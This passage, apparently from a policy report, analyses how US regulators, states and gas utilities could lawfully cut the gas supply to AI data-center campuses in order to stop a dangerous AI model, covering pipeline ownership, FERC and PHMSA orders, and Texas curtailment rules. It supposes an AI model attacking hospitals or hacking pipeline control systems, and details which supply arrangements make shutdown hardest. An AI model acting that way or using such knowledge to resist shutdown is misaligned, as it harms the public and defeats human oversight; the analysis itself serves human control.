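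These challenges also used to delay construction. A FERC rule kept companies from starting work while the agency considered certain requests to reconsider, but FERC repealed the rule in October 2025. It confirmed the repeal in February 2026, according to Climate Solutions Law (2026), a law firm's blog. A company can now build while FERC considers those requests, although a court could order the company to stop.

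### FERC's plans for faster approvals

FERC is trying to give up more of its power to delay gas projects. On October 15, 2026, it proposed a blanket program that would let LNG plants modify certain equipment without individual approval. The same day, it issued a draft policy that would stop requiring computer models of how air pollution from gas projects spreads. Troutman Energy Report's *Natural Gas*, a law firm's running summary of FERC decisions, describes both.

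The October proposals would make little difference to a campus's own lateral. The blanket program would apply to LNG plants, and air modeling matters mainly for projects with compressors or other polluting equipment. Green Chile has no compressors. Still, the proposals show that FERC is moving to ease its rules for gas projects. Its chairman, Laura Swett, said that infrastructure bottlenecks were the only thing restricting access to American gas (Howland, 2026, *FERC proposes easing regulatory pathway for gas pipeline, LNG projects*).

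An earlier proposal, from May 2026, would matter much more for AI campuses. It would let interstate pipelines build a wider range of projects under their blanket certificates and would roughly double the cost limits, according to FERC's *Item C-1*. Green Chile's cost works out at about $3.4 million a mile, which gives a rough idea of how long a lateral each limit would allow:

| Type of blanket project | Normal limit | Proposed limit | Length at Green Chile's cost per mile |
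|---|---|---|---|
| No FERC decision needed | $14.5 million | $30 million | From about 4 miles to about 9 |
| Prior notice and 60 days for protests | $41.1 million | $86 million | From about 12 miles to about 25 |

A company could therefore build a nine-mile lateral to a data center without giving anyone the chance to protest to FERC, provided the project met the program's other conditions. Under the new limits, Green Chile would still have needed prior notice, so the protests could still have stopped its fast approval. FERC took comments on the May proposal until July 27. In the meantime, it has extended the temporary $61.65 million limit to projects that enter service by the end of May 2028.

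Political pressure also favors speed. Public Citizen's protest quotes an adviser to the White House's National Energy Dominance Council as telling an energy conference in March that no federal agency would stand in the way of energy projects. A future administration could want to block a particular campus's pipeline, but the pipeline might already be built by then.

If the government wanted to be able to close these lines later, the certificate would be a good place to provide for it. FERC could require the pipeline company to equip a new lateral with a valve it can close remotely from outside the campus, and to say in advance how it would carry out a lawful shutdown order. Those conditions would also be useful in a fire or a pipe rupture, which would make them easier to justify under the Natural Gas Act. They would not give FERC the power to order a shutdown.

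## Does it matter who owns the last stretch of pipe?

Ownership matters less than a developer might hope. A data center company or its power supplier can own the lateral to its campus, and FERC may then have no jurisdiction over that pipe. But the gas usually still has to come through a tap on someone else's pipeline, and that pipeline's owner could close the tap. A campus with its own wells could avoid this, but the best current example is far from running a large data center on them.

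| Who owns the line | Project | Likely regulator of the line | Outside company that could close the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pipeline company | Power plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania | FERC | National Fuel Gas Supply, which owns the lateral |
| The power supplier | Project Kilby in West Texas, for Microsoft | Railroad Commission of Texas | Whoever owns the pipeline that the lateral connects to |
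| A company that also owns the power plants | Williams's plants in Ohio, for Meta | The state of Ohio | Two interstate pipeline companies, acting together |
| The campus or a gas producer, using nearby wells | TECfusions, near Pittsburgh | Pennsylvania's environmental regulator | The wells' operator, if it is a separate company |

### Why build a private pipe?

Two paper mills in Washington state built a nine-mile pipeline around 1990 to bypass Cascade, their local gas utility. Cascade charged them $0.70 per MMBtu for local transport, and they expected their own line to cost $0.20, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Cascade Natural Gas Corporation v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (10th Cir. 1992). The same $0.50 saving would be worth about $16 million a year to a 360 MW power plant running at full output.

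For an AI company, avoiding FERC's procedures is probably worth more than that. FERC had to approve only the tap and meter on the interstate pipeline that fed the mills. If Oracle had built the Green Chile line itself, Transwestern might likewise have needed approval only for a tap. The tap would probably have been cheap enough for the blanket category that requires no FERC decision. Oracle would still have needed permission to cross state and federal land.

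### Which pipes FERC does not regulate

A pipe can be in interstate commerce without crossing a state line, because gas that crosses one at any stage is in interstate commerce for its entire journey. The Natural Gas Act, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, exempts several kinds of pipe that this broad definition might otherwise cover.

Local distribution is exempt. It means selling gas at retail and delivering it, normally through a network of local pipes, as MLGW does in Memphis. A company that asks for the exemption may not get it. NGO Transmission asked FERC to reclassify its roughly 170 miles of pipeline and three underground storage facilities as local distribution. FERC refused in April 2025 because they did not serve end users in the way a local utility does, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Denies NGO Transmission, Inc.'s Application to Abandon Jurisdictional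 Facilities* (2025).

A 1954 exemption covers Hinshaw pipelines, which are named after the congressman who sponsored it. To qualify, a company must receive the gas from another company within the state or at its border, all of that gas must be burned in the state, and a state commission must regulate the company's rates and service. Some companies set up their pipelines to qualify. *Docket No. 22-00138* (Booher, 2023), a filing with Tennessee's utility commission, describes one such line that runs from an interstate pipeline to a Ford factory campus.

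The act does not explicitly exempt a factory's or data center's own pipe, and FERC has not always treated such pipes the same way. In 1987 Volkswagen asked FERC to rule that a six-mile line to a Pennsylvania car plant was an intrastate pipeline. A Volkswagen subsidiary owned the line, used it to serve only the plant, and charged nothing for its use. Pennsylvania did not regulate the line, and gas utilities complained that Volkswagen was trying to escape all oversight.

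FERC turned Volkswagen down in *Volkswagen of America, Inc* (1988). It held that the line was the last segment of interstate transport that began in Texas and Louisiana. But it added that the line might qualify for the Hinshaw exemption if Pennsylvania chose to regulate it.

Two years later FERC approved the tap for the paper mills without claiming authority over their nine-mile pipe. The Tenth Circuit noted that the pipe had sometimes been called "nonjurisdictional" but did not have to decide whether that was correct. The difference may be that the mills extended their own plant piping, while Volkswagen used a separate pipeline company. An AI developer that wanted to avoid FERC jurisdiction would be safest with a line that the state had agreed to regulate.

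### When a pipeline company owns the lateral

National Fuel Gas Supply's lateral to Shippingport will be seven miles long. The company has a preliminary agreement to deliver 205,000 Dth a day, according to S&P Global's *Gas utilities in the US advance data center deals* (2025). At the usual heat rate, that would fuel about 850 MW of turbines. The developer plans 3 GW, so it will probably need much more gas later.

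FERC regulates the lateral even though all of it is in Pennsylvania. Behnke (2023), in *Safety Jurisdiction Over Natural Gas Pipelines*, explains that the Hinshaw exemption requires the gas to come from another company. An interstate pipeline company that delivers gas into its own lateral doesn't meet that condition.

A lateral owned by the interstate pipeline company is the easiest kind for a government to shut off physically, because a company with no stake in the computing controls the pipe right up to the campus. But it also gives the campus the most legal protection, since the pipeline company can't abandon the lateral without FERC's approval. A state-regulated lateral doesn't have that federal protection, although a tap on an interstate pipeline still does.

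The main line and the lateral can also belong to different companies. In 1997, the interstate pipeline company KNW asked FERC for permission to build a lateral from another company's main line to two factories in Colorado, according to the Tenth Circuit (1999). In such a case, either company could stop the gas.

### When the power supplier owns it

Project Kilby is a planned 2.67 GW gas plant next to a Microsoft data center in Reeves County, Texas. Chevron is developing it with Joulent, a power company that the investment firm Engine No. 1 set up, and will sell the electricity to Microsoft for 20 years. The plant will start without a grid connection. Chevron will build a roughly 20-mile lateral pipeline to the Waha hub, where several pipelines meet, according to Argus' *Early gas turbine bet key to Chevron-Microsoft deal* (2026).

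Construction had not started in June 2026, and Chevron expected to make its final investment decision by the end of the year, according to the Washington Examiner's *Chevron strikes agreement with Microsoft to power Texas data center* (2026). Microsoft is due to receive the first power in 2028.

The Railroad Commission of Texas will probably regulate the lateral. If the gas comes only from Texas wells and stays in the state, FERC has no jurisdiction over the lateral. The Permian Basin, the oil and gas field around Waha, extends into New Mexico, so some of the gas at the hub may have crossed a state line. If it has, Chevron could still seek the Hinshaw exemption or argue that the lateral is part of its own plant.

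At full output, Kilby would burn about 640 million cubic feet of gas a day, roughly 2.5% of what the Permian Basin produces. E&E News' *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* notes that Chevron already has extensive operations in the area. Chevron's wells in the basin probably produce more gas than Kilby needs, and the company might one day connect some of them directly to the plant. Going through Waha is simpler, because the hub has plenty of gas even when particular wells are down.

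### When one company owns the pipe and the power plant

Williams is building gas plants in Ohio that will supply Meta. Williams' subsidiary Will-Power OH will build and operate the 200 MW Socrates South plant, and a Meta affiliate will buy all of its electricity, according to Power Magazine's *New 200-MW Gas-Fired Plant in Ohio Will Power Meta Data Center*. A second 200 MW plant, Socrates North, will have no physical connection to the grid, according to the Ohio Power Siting Board's *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2025).

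Williams also owns Aristotle, the pipeline that will supply these and other plants. The company had finished the first phase by May 2026, and DiChristopher and Staines report that it made the line bigger than its current projects need to serve more data centers later.

Ohio appears to regulate the line. Will-Power's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility* shows that the pipeline subsidiary applied to the Ohio Power Siting Board for permission to build a booster station and connecting pipes. The board's authority covers most large, high-pressure gas pipelines, but not those under exclusive federal jurisdiction, according to the Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4906.01* (2025). So Williams presumably believes that FERC does not have exclusive jurisdiction over Aristotle.

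It is less clear which exemption Williams is relying on. A Hinshaw pipeline's rates and service must be regulated, and approval from a siting board alone doesn't meet that requirement. As long as Aristotle serves only Williams's own plants, the company could describe it as private plant piping. That would be harder to argue if the line also carried gas for others.

This arrangement gives Williams more reason than an ordinary pipeline company to resist a cut-off, because it would lose its electricity sales too. But the arrangement may also make closing the gas valve unnecessary. Williams operates the generators, so a government with authority over the company could order it to switch them off. That would be faster than waiting for the pipe to empty, and it would not require Meta's cooperation. The same could be true at Kilby, where a Chevron subsidiary will supply Microsoft's electricity.

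### Closing the tap instead

If a company that owns both the lateral and the power plant refused to shut off the gas, a government could instead order the operator of the pipeline that supplies the lateral to do so. That order would often be slower to take effect and harder to justify legally than one would expect from the physical layout.

FERC has exclusive authority over taps on interstate pipelines. Washington's utility commission asked for at least a share of that authority in the paper mill case, and the Tenth Circuit refused. A state commission therefore probably couldn't order an interstate pipeline to close a tap, and FERC could do so only in a shortage, if at all. An order to close the tap should go to its owner, but the power to give that order would have to come from some other law.

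Shutting off the gas also takes longer to stop the turbines, because the nearest valve that an outside party controls is now at the far end of the lateral. If Chevron's line had the same diameter and pressure as Green Chile, the gas left in 20 miles of it would run Kilby at full output for about 24 minutes. A line for such a large plant would probably be wider and hold more gas.

If a plant gets gas from two companies' pipelines, as Williams plans in Ohio, the government would have to order both companies to stop deliveries. The 4.4 GW Homer City plant in Pennsylvania, which will also power data centers, may have two suppliers. The chief executive of Enbridge, which owns one of the pipelines involved, told investors that the plant was negotiating supply agreements with Enbridge and another company, S&P Global reported. If the gas comes from a hub like Waha, closing one of the pipelines that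 feed the hub would do little, because gas from the others could replace the lost supply. The government would have to close the lateral's connection to the hub.

If the upstream pipeline is intrastate, FERC has little or no authority over the tap. FERC's *Interstate vs. Intrastate Pipelines* explains that some intrastate lines also carry gas for interstate customers, and that FERC oversees the rates and conditions of that service. The state still regulates the pipeline itself. Intrastate supply will be common in Texas, where Atmos Energy has agreed to ship about 30 billion cubic feet of gas a year, enough to generate about 340 MW, through its own intrastate system to a data center with an on-site gas plant. Any order to close such a line would have to come from Texas or from a federal power outside the Natural Gas Act.

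Gas delivered by pipeline would be hardest to cut off if the plant's developer owned the upstream line as well as the last stretch. Williams might come close to this in Utah, where it is building a pipeline to its own power plant at Meta's Eagle Mountain data center. Williams also owns MountainWest, an interstate pipeline company that operates in the state. If MountainWest supplies the plant, Williams will own the main line, the last stretch and the turbines.

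Splitting a business into subsidiaries doesn't necessarily avoid FERC regulation. Behnke notes that courts give FERC considerable latitude to decide whether two affiliates are really separate companies for the Hinshaw exemption. FERC has also said it may treat a pipeline and an affiliated gathering company as one if they act together to frustrate its regulation, but a federal appeals court rejected its attempt to do that in a case involving Williams.

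### Campuses with their own wells

TECfusions, a data center developer, is turning Alcoa's former research center northeast of Pittsburgh into an AI campus. The company told Bisnow in *'Go Where The Gas Is'* that the site has two pads of shale gas wells and a processing plant that takes gas from 13 nearby wells. Extraction, processing and power generation would all happen on the campus, so the gas would not need to enter a public pipeline.

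TECfusions wants to expand the site to 3 GW over about 20 years. It plans to take 280 MW from the local electric utility and generate the rest from its own gas, according to Stepler's *Upper Burrell data center to use natural gas*.

The campus is still small. Its first customer, the cloud company TensorWave, started with 10 MW of computing, according to Audacy's *Major AI data center now operational in New Kensington* (2026). Reports conflict on whether the campus uses gas yet. WPXI's *TECfusions data center in New Kensington now up & running* describes turbines as the current power source and the wells as part of the long-term plan. Baxtel's *TECfusions*, a data center directory profile, describes the first hall as running on the existing utility connection.

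A 10 MW data center would need about 2.4 million cubic feet of gas a day, which one good shale well could supply. The 13 wells could run about 160 MW if each now produces 3 million cubic feet a day, which is a guess. Generating the other 2,720 MW of the full campus would take about 650 million cubic feet a day. A new well in this region might produce 10 to 20 million a day at first, but its output usually falls by more than half within a year or two. TECfusions would need dozens of new wells and would have to keep drilling to make up for their falling output, so it would probably connect the campus to a pipeline as well.

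The site may already be connected to an outside pipeline. The wells and processing plant served other customers before the data center arrived, so some pipe presumably carried their gas away. If that pipe can also bring gas in, closing the wells would not be enough to cut off the power plant's supply.

#### Ordering the wells shut

FERC has no authority over these wells, because the Natural Gas Act leaves gas production and gathering to the states. In Pennsylvania, the Department of Environmental Protection regulates them. It can suspend a well's permit or order an operator to stop work over violations of the state's oil and gas law. In 2010 it ordered Cabot Oil & Gas to plug three wells that it blamed for methane in drinking water at Dimock. An operator can appeal, but the appeal doesn't automatically put the order on hold.

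The Railroad Commission of Texas can cancel the certificate that a well's operator needs to produce and sell gas. In 1931 the governor of Texas declared martial law in the East Texas oil field and sent the National Guard to shut the wells, because overproduction had made the price of oil collapse. The Supreme Court ruled in *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932) that conditions there had not justified using military power to limit production.

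These powers are faster than anything FERC has, since an operator can shut in a well by closing a valve at the wellhead. But the regulators have them to prevent waste, protect the environment and divide a gas field fairly among its owners. They could justify closing a well because it leaks, but probably not because its gas powers a dangerous AI model, unless the legislature changed the law.

A legislature may have quite a lot of freedom to restrict what people do with gas from their own wells. In *Walls v. Midland Carbon* (1920) the Supreme Court upheld a Wyoming law that stopped a factory from burning natural gas to make carbon black, a pigment, because the process wasted nearly all the heat. That law was meant to conserve gas, so a law against using gas for certain kinds of computing would need a different justification, such as public safety.

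Ownership matters again when someone has to carry out the order. If a separate gas producer runs the wells, the state can deal with a company that has much less at stake in the data center. If TECfusions runs them, the state would be ordering the developer to shut down its own supply. Officials could close any wells outside the campus themselves. To close wells inside it, they would have to enter the site, where they could switch off the power instead.

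## Could pipeline safety regulators shut the line?

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, can order a pipeline shut within days without first holding a hearing. FERC cannot act nearly as fast against a working line outside a shortage. But PHMSA has to find a hazard in the pipeline itself, so it could not lawfully close a sound lateral just because a dangerous AI model was running at the other end.

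### PHMSA's orders

Federal law gives the Secretary of Transportation three kinds of order for unsafe pipelines, and the Secretary has delegated them to PHMSA.

| | Corrective action order | Safety order | Emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| What PHMSA must find | The pipeline is or would be hazardous to life, property or the environment | A condition of the pipeline poses an "integrity risk" to the public, property or the environment | An unsafe condition or practice is an imminent hazard or is causing one |
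| Can it come before a hearing? | Yes, if waiting would probably cause serious harm | No | Yes |
| Who reviews it | PHMSA at a hearing, then a federal appeals court | The same | PHMSA in a formal review, then a federal district court |
| How long it lasts | Until PHMSA decides the hazard is gone | Until the operator fixes the condition | No fixed limit, but it can lapse 30 days after an operator challenges it |

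PHMSA would normally shut a single line with a corrective action order. The U.S. Code's *Title 49, §60112* lets it find a pipeline hazardous because of how the line operates or because of the equipment, materials or methods used in it. The order can then suspend or restrict the pipeline's use. The operator need not have broken any rule, as a Federal Register notice explained in 1980. Anyone the order harms, probably including a data center that has lost its gas, has 89 days to ask an appeals court to review it.

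Safety orders are for problems that can wait, such as corrosion that may get worse over several years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety orders* lists inspection, testing and repair as examples of corrective action but does not mention suspending a pipeline's use. PHMSA could argue that a shutdown counts as "other appropriate action", but the notice and hearing would take weeks or months first.

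Congress added emergency orders in 2016 so that PHMSA could act quickly on a hazard that affects many pipeline companies at once, according to PHMSA (2019). One of PHMSA's examples is a natural disaster, as quoted in *PHMSA Updates its Latest Enforcement Tool*, a summary by the law firm Bracewell. An emergency order may go only as far as necessary to end the hazard. The U.S. Code's *Administrative*, the section that covers these orders, requires PHMSA to consider how an order would affect gas customers, the economy and national security, and to explain in writing why the other two kinds of order would not be enough. That explanation would be hard to write for one lateral, because PHMSA can issue a corrective action order just as quickly.

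An emergency order can outlast its 30-day limit. The 30 days start only when a company subject to the order files a challenge, and PHMSA can keep the order in force by finding in writing that the hazard still exists. If PHMSA ordered a pipeline company to stop serving a campus and the company was willing to comply, the 30 days might never start. The campus could not file the challenge itself, because the order would bind the pipeline company, but the campus could probably sue under general administrative law. Once an order has lasted a year, PHMSA has to reassess the hazard. If the hazard remains, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Emergency orders* requires PHMSA to start writing a regular rule to address it.

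### The Coolidge shutdown

El Paso Natural Gas, a Kinder Morgan company, owns Line 2000, a 745-mile pipeline that carries gas from West Texas across Arizona toward California. At about 5:40 a.m. on August 15, 2021, the line ruptured and exploded near Coolidge, southeast of Phoenix. The fire killed two people in a farmhouse and sent a third to the hospital. The company closed a valve downstream of the break after 49 minutes and one upstream after 80, according to PHMSA's *Corrective Action Order* (2021).

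PHMSA issued that order four days after the rupture, without a hearing. It reasoned that the cause and some characteristics of the pipe were still unknown, and that the line might fail again. El Paso had 10 days to ask for a hearing.

The order kept a 39-mile section shut. It also limited the pressure along the entire line to 80% of what it had been at the break, which works out at about 560 psig instead of 700. Before reopening the closed section, El Paso had to:

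- review its records for similar defects elsewhere in the section, and repair what it found
- get PHMSA's approval for a complete restart plan
- warn local emergency services and neighboring landowners
- restart in daylight, raising the pressure in steps and holding each one for at least two hours while crews checked for leaks

Separately, the order required laboratory tests on the failed pipe, an investigation of the cause and a plan for repairs along the whole line.

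All this took much longer than issuing the order. In April 2022, El Paso told customers that the lower pressure had effectively taken a long stretch of the line out of service, well beyond the closed section (S&P Global, 2022). PHMSA lifted the pressure limit on February 6, 2023, according to Luti (2023), and gas began to flow again nine days later, 18 months after the rupture. PHMSA's *Enforcement Action Details* shows that the case stayed open until September 2024.

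An analyst quoted in EnergyNow's *Gas Pipeline Restart Is Set to Bring Price Relief to California* (2023) expected the restart to add about 600 million cubic feet a day to the region's supply. That much gas could run about 2,500 MW of turbines at the usual heat rate, more than xAI had at Southaven in July 2026. So a PHMSA order can keep enough gas off the market to stop the largest AI campus for a significant time.

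Acting this quickly also seems to be routine for PHMSA. When another El Paso line failed near Williams, Arizona, in August 2001, regulators issued an order three days later. The Office of Pipeline Safety's *Post Hearing Decision Confirming Corrective Action Order* upheld it after a hearing.

In both cases, though, the pipeline had already failed. At Coolidge, El Paso had closed the broken section itself, and PHMSA only forbade the company to reopen it. The statute doesn't require PHMSA to wait for an accident, but without one it would need other evidence of danger, such as an inspection that found cracks. PHMSA is unlikely to find such evidence on a lateral built for an AI campus in the past two years.

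### Does a dangerous AI model count as a pipeline hazard?

Pipeline safety regulators almost certainly could not shut the line, though the wording of the law leaves some room for argument. PHMSA can act if operating a pipeline "is or would be hazardous to life", and the statute does not say that the harm has to come from leaking or burning gas. If an AI model were attacking hospitals, a government lawyer could argue that operating the lateral that supplied gas to its power plant was hazardous to life.

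The emergency order provision offers an even better argument. It defines an imminent hazard as a condition "relating to" a pipeline facility that is likely to cause death or serious harm before a normal proceeding could finish. The Supreme Court has often read "relating to" broadly, and the use of a pipeline's gas does, in a sense, relate to the pipeline.

The rest of the law, however, suggests that this power covers only dangers from pipelines themselves. The law's stated purpose is to protect people from the risks of pipelines and pipeline transportation. Before issuing a corrective action order, PHMSA has to consider the pipe's age and manufacture, how corrosive its contents are, the pressure, the terrain and how many people live nearby. PHMSA may also consider "other factors", but courts usually read a catch-all at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind.

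The Supreme Court has also warned that phrases like "relate to" would have no limit if judges read them literally, because everything is related to everything else. Under the government's reading, PHMSA could cut off gas to a cigarette factory because smoking kills people.

The closest precedent is probably *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022). During the Covid pandemic, the federal workplace safety agency used an emergency power to require large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked the rule. It accepted that Covid was dangerous and that people caught it at work, but held that Congress had given the agency power over workplace hazards, not over public health in general. A pipeline safety regulator would have a weaker argument for shutting the line, because Covid spread inside the workplaces that the agency regulated, while the danger from an AI model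 would be outside the pipeline.

PHMSA would have a much stronger case if the model were attacking pipelines. A model that had broken into the control systems of several gas companies might be able to cause explosions, which would be an imminent hazard under any interpretation of the term. PHMSA could then order those companies to disconnect their controls from the internet and operate their valves by hand. Closing the campus's lateral would be harder to justify, because the order may go only as far as necessary. But if the attack continued after the companies had tried everything else, a court might accept closing the lateral too.

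#### A safety order with another motive

Officials might instead look for a fault in the lateral and cite it as the reason for closing the line. A court would probably uphold the order if the fault was real and serious, even if the officials also wanted the computers to stop. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court said that judges should not reject an agency's stated reason just because the agency also had others.

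However, the order would have to end once the operator had fixed the fault, which might take only days or weeks on a short, new pipe. PHMSA would also have to justify a complete shutdown when lower pressure might be safe enough. A 20% cut like the one at Coolidge would lower the pressure in a lateral from 900 to 720 psig, still well above the roughly 500 psig that many large turbines need. The lateral couldn't carry as much gas at that pressure, but the campus might still be able to run normally.

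If the fault was invented or trivial, the order would probably fail. In the same 2019 case, the Court stopped the government from adding a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation was contrived. The campus's lawyers would ask how PHMSA had treated similar pipes elsewhere, and whether anyone had been worried about this one before the AI became a problem.

They could ask a court to suspend the order within days, but it would stay in force until the court did, and a campus as dependent on gas as Southaven would already have stopped. An unlawful order could therefore work briefly, but a federal official would have to knowingly sign a false finding. Pipeline companies might also be slower to obey the next order, even if it concerned a pipe that was about to explode.

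### Which pipes the safety rules cover

Federal safety rules cover nearly all the pipe between a main pipeline and the customer's meter. They generally class a pipe as a transmission line if it carries gas to a "large volume customer" that is not supplied through a local distribution system. Power plants are given as an example of such a customer, so Energy Transfer's lateral at Abilene should count as a transmission line. In Memphis, MLGW's connection to Colossus 1 is probably a distribution line, which must meet different safety standards.

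A pipeline's ownership matters less under the safety rules than it does at FERC. Chevron's planned 20-mile lateral to Project Kilby would probably be a transmission line under those rules even if FERC had no jurisdiction over it, because the rules also apply to intrastate pipes.

Pipeline safety rules usually stop applying at the customer's meter. Past that point, the pipes and booster compressors that feed the turbines are mostly the responsibility of fire officials, building inspectors and workplace safety regulators. This exemption would do little to protect a campus, because PHMSA could order the operator of the pipe outside the fence to shut it down. But a campus that burned gas only from wells on its own land might have few or no pipes that PHMSA regulates.

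### How the states share enforcement

PHMSA enforces the safety rules for interstate pipelines itself and leaves most intrastate pipelines to the states. The U.S. Code's pipeline safety chapter, *Pipelines* (2011), provides two ways for states to take on this work. Under a certification, a state agency confirms each year that it has adopted the federal standards and is enforcing them, and the federal government pays part of the cost. Under an agreement, a state inspects pipelines and reports violations to PHMSA, which decides how to respond.

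States can also help with interstate lines. After the Coolidge rupture, the Arizona Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, investigated alongside PHMSA, but only PHMSA issued the order.

Texas, Tennessee and Mississippi all have certified agencies. The Railroad Commission of Texas would normally decide on a safety shutdown at Abilene if an intrastate line such as Hugh Brinson supplied the gas, and the Tennessee Public Utility Commission would decide on one at Memphis. At Southaven, PHMSA would decide if Texas Gas or another interstate company owned the line, and the Mississippi Public Service Commission would decide if an intrastate company did.

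A state's certification limits PHMSA's power to enforce safety standards on intrastate lines. It may not remove PHMSA's separate power to declare a line hazardous and order it shut, but PHMSA would probably let the state act first unless the state refused. Asking a state agency to issue the order would run into the same basic problem, because a certified agency's safety program also concerns the condition of pipes. Any other powers a state has over gas supplies come from its own laws.

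### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Neither Congress nor PHMSA appears to have changed these order powers in 2025 or the first half of 2026, but Congress has been revising the pipeline safety law. The Senate passed its bill, S. 2975, on April 29, 2026. The bill's text, printed in the Congressional Record as *Pipeline Integrity, Protection, and Enhancement for Leveraging Investments in the Nation's Energy* (2026), would raise the basic maximum fine for a violation from $200,000 to $400,000 a day, before inflation adjustments. It would also let a company facing a penalty of more than $1 million ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge.

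Those changes would not make it harder or easier to shut a line quickly. Current law keeps PHMSA's ordinary enforcement procedures separate from its procedures for all three kinds of order, and the Senate bill's enforcement section would keep them separate. Judging by its title, another section, "Transporting gas", could affect which pipes the law covers.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved its own pipeline safety bill on July 21 (Picon, 2026, *Committee approves bipartisan pipeline safety bill*). The two chambers then had to agree on a final version.

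PHMSA could change its procedures by writing new rules, but only Congress could let it close a sound pipeline because of what a customer was doing with the gas. A pipeline safety bill would be a convenient place to add that power, but the Senate bill's enforcement provisions don't include it. Congress could, for example, let PHMSA order a lateral closed once another agency had formally found that the computing at the campus was an immediate danger to life. PHMSA already knows which companies operate the country's transmission lines and has experience issuing orders that they obey within hours.

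## What could a state or the local gas utility do?

Memphis is probably where a campus's gas could lawfully be cut off fastest. Under its own rules, MLGW stops service immediately, without notice if necessary, when an authority with jurisdiction tells it to. Regulators in Texas and Mississippi have no obvious power to stop deliveries outside a shortage or a safety problem, so a cut-off there would probably take an emergency order from the governor. A governor probably couldn't order an interstate pipeline to stop deliveries, though, and one may supply Southaven.

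### Which companies a state can give orders to

Federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress gave FERC control of interstate gas transport, so a state that ordered an interstate pipeline to stop serving a campus would be exercising FERC's authority. In *Northern Natural Gas v. State Corporation Commission of Kansas* (1963), the Supreme Court rejected a milder order, in which Kansas told an interstate pipeline how to divide its purchases among the wells in a gas field. The Court held that the order interfered with federal regulation.

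States can still regulate intrastate pipelines, local utilities and the customer. In *ONEOK v. Learjet* (2015), the Supreme Court let gas buyers sue interstate pipelines under state antitrust law for manipulating prices. The Court focused on the target of the state law, and antitrust law applies to businesses in general. A state order forbidding a campus to burn gas would target the campus, so it would probably survive a preemption challenge even if an interstate pipeline lost a customer. But the order would work only if the operator obeyed it.

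A state could also try to ban gas sales to the campus. In *Panhandle Eastern Pipe Line v. Public Service Commission of Indiana* (1947), the Supreme Court allowed states to regulate an interstate pipeline's direct sales to factories. A ban would achieve little today, because the campus could buy its gas in another state and the pipeline would still have to carry it.

### Texas: where a campus ranks in a shortage

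The Railroad Commission has a rule for sharing out gas when an intrastate pipeline or local utility can't supply all its firm customers. The commission rewrote it in 2022, after the previous year's winter storm. The current text, the Railroad Commission of Texas' *Curtailment Plan*, sets this order, with the customers at the bottom losing their gas first:

| Rank | Firm customers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Homes, hospitals, water plants, emergency services, and the local gas systems that serve them |
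| 2 | Power plants registered with the grid operator |
| 3 | Industrial and commercial sites, but only for the minimum gas they need to prevent danger, and only if no other fuel would do |
| 4 | Small industrial and ordinary commercial users, below 3 million cubic feet a day |
| 5 | Large industrial and commercial users that would have to cut production and can't use another fuel |
| 6 | The same, but able to use another fuel |
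| 7 | Everyone else |

Customers with interruptible service lose their gas before any of these.

A power plant that serves only its own campus ranks with industrial users, not grid power stations. The first draft of the rule was unclear about this, and local gas utilities and the state's public power association asked the commission to leave out plants that only make electricity for the customer's own use. The commission agreed, according to *Adoption of Amendments to §7.455 and Repeal of §7.305* (Cochran, 2022), a memo from its legal staff. It classified plants by whether they are registered, which for most of Texas means registered with ERCOT.

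OpenAI's off-grid campus in Shackelford County would therefore probably rank fifth, assuming an intrastate pipeline supplies it. If the Abilene expansion runs without the grid, it would probably also rank fifth, or sixth if its turbines can burn diesel.

The existing Abilene turbines are harder to rank because their priority depends partly on whether they are registered with ERCOT. They may be, since the site has a grid connection. If so, they rank second, just below homes and hospitals, because the definition of a power plant includes registered backup systems. If not, the five turbines that may be able to burn diesel would rank sixth and the other five fifth. All ten could fall to seventh once the grid can carry the whole campus, because the fifth and sixth ranks are for customers that would have to cut production without gas.

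A developer with a grid connection could therefore move its plant up several places by registering it. The pipeline company wouldn't have to check much, because the rule lets it rely on what customers say about how they use the gas.

#### Why the ranking would rarely help

The ranking applies only when a gas utility decides that it may not be able to serve all its firm customers. (In Texas, "gas utility" includes many intrastate pipeline companies.) Producers asked for the rule to apply only when the commission ordered it, but Cochran records that the commission refused. The utility therefore has a lot of discretion over when to declare a shortage, but it couldn't honestly do so on a mild day with plenty of gas in its pipes.

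A state's power to cut supply also depends on who owns the gas. In *Railroad Commission of Texas v. City of Austin* (1975), the Texas Supreme Court held that the commission can apportion gas that a utility owns but can't take gas from other owners just because it is in a utility's pipe. The commission can still decide who gets to use the pipe when space is short. The rule would have little effect on a campus that owned its gas and had a lateral to itself, unless space ran short farther upstream.

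A pipeline company could prepare for an AI emergency by filing its own curtailment plan. The first three ranks have to stay as they are, but the company could propose ranking AI campuses below every other industrial user. The commission's staff can approve a plan if no customer asks for a hearing within 30 days, though a data center company surely would ask for one.

The commission can also change the ranking quickly in a crisis. BIC Magazine reported that at an emergency meeting during the 2021 storm, the commission moved power plants that served homes and hospitals up to second place. It could presumably move AI campuses to the bottom, but that would stop a campus only if gas was short enough for the cuts to reach it.

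#### Permits and fines

Texas pipeline operators need a permit from the Railroad Commission and must renew it every year. The commission can revoke the permit after a hearing, with 10 days' notice, if the operator is breaking state law or the commission's rules. It can also fine an operator up to $200,000 a day for each safety violation.

None of this would help against Energy Transfer if the company was following the rules. Supplying gas to a dangerous customer is not a violation, and Texas law forbids gas utilities from discriminating between customers when they apportion gas. Revoking a permit could also stop gas to every other customer on the same system. These powers would be more useful for enforcing an order that someone else had the authority to give.

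### Memphis: what the gas utility can do

In May 2025 the NAACP asked the county health department and MLGW's board to stop xAI's operations at Colossus 1. MLGW's president, Doug McGowen, replied that the utility must serve customers without discrimination and has no role in authorizing or supervising the turbines, according to the Tri-State Defender.

McGowen was right that air pollution is the health department's job. But MLGW controls the gas service, and its rules give it several grounds for stopping that service. MLGW's *Electric, Gas and Water Service Policy Manual* (2017) is part of every customer's contract. Three of its provisions could apply to an AI emergency:

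- **An order from outside.** MLGW will cut off a customer immediately if "any authority having such jurisdiction" instructs it to.
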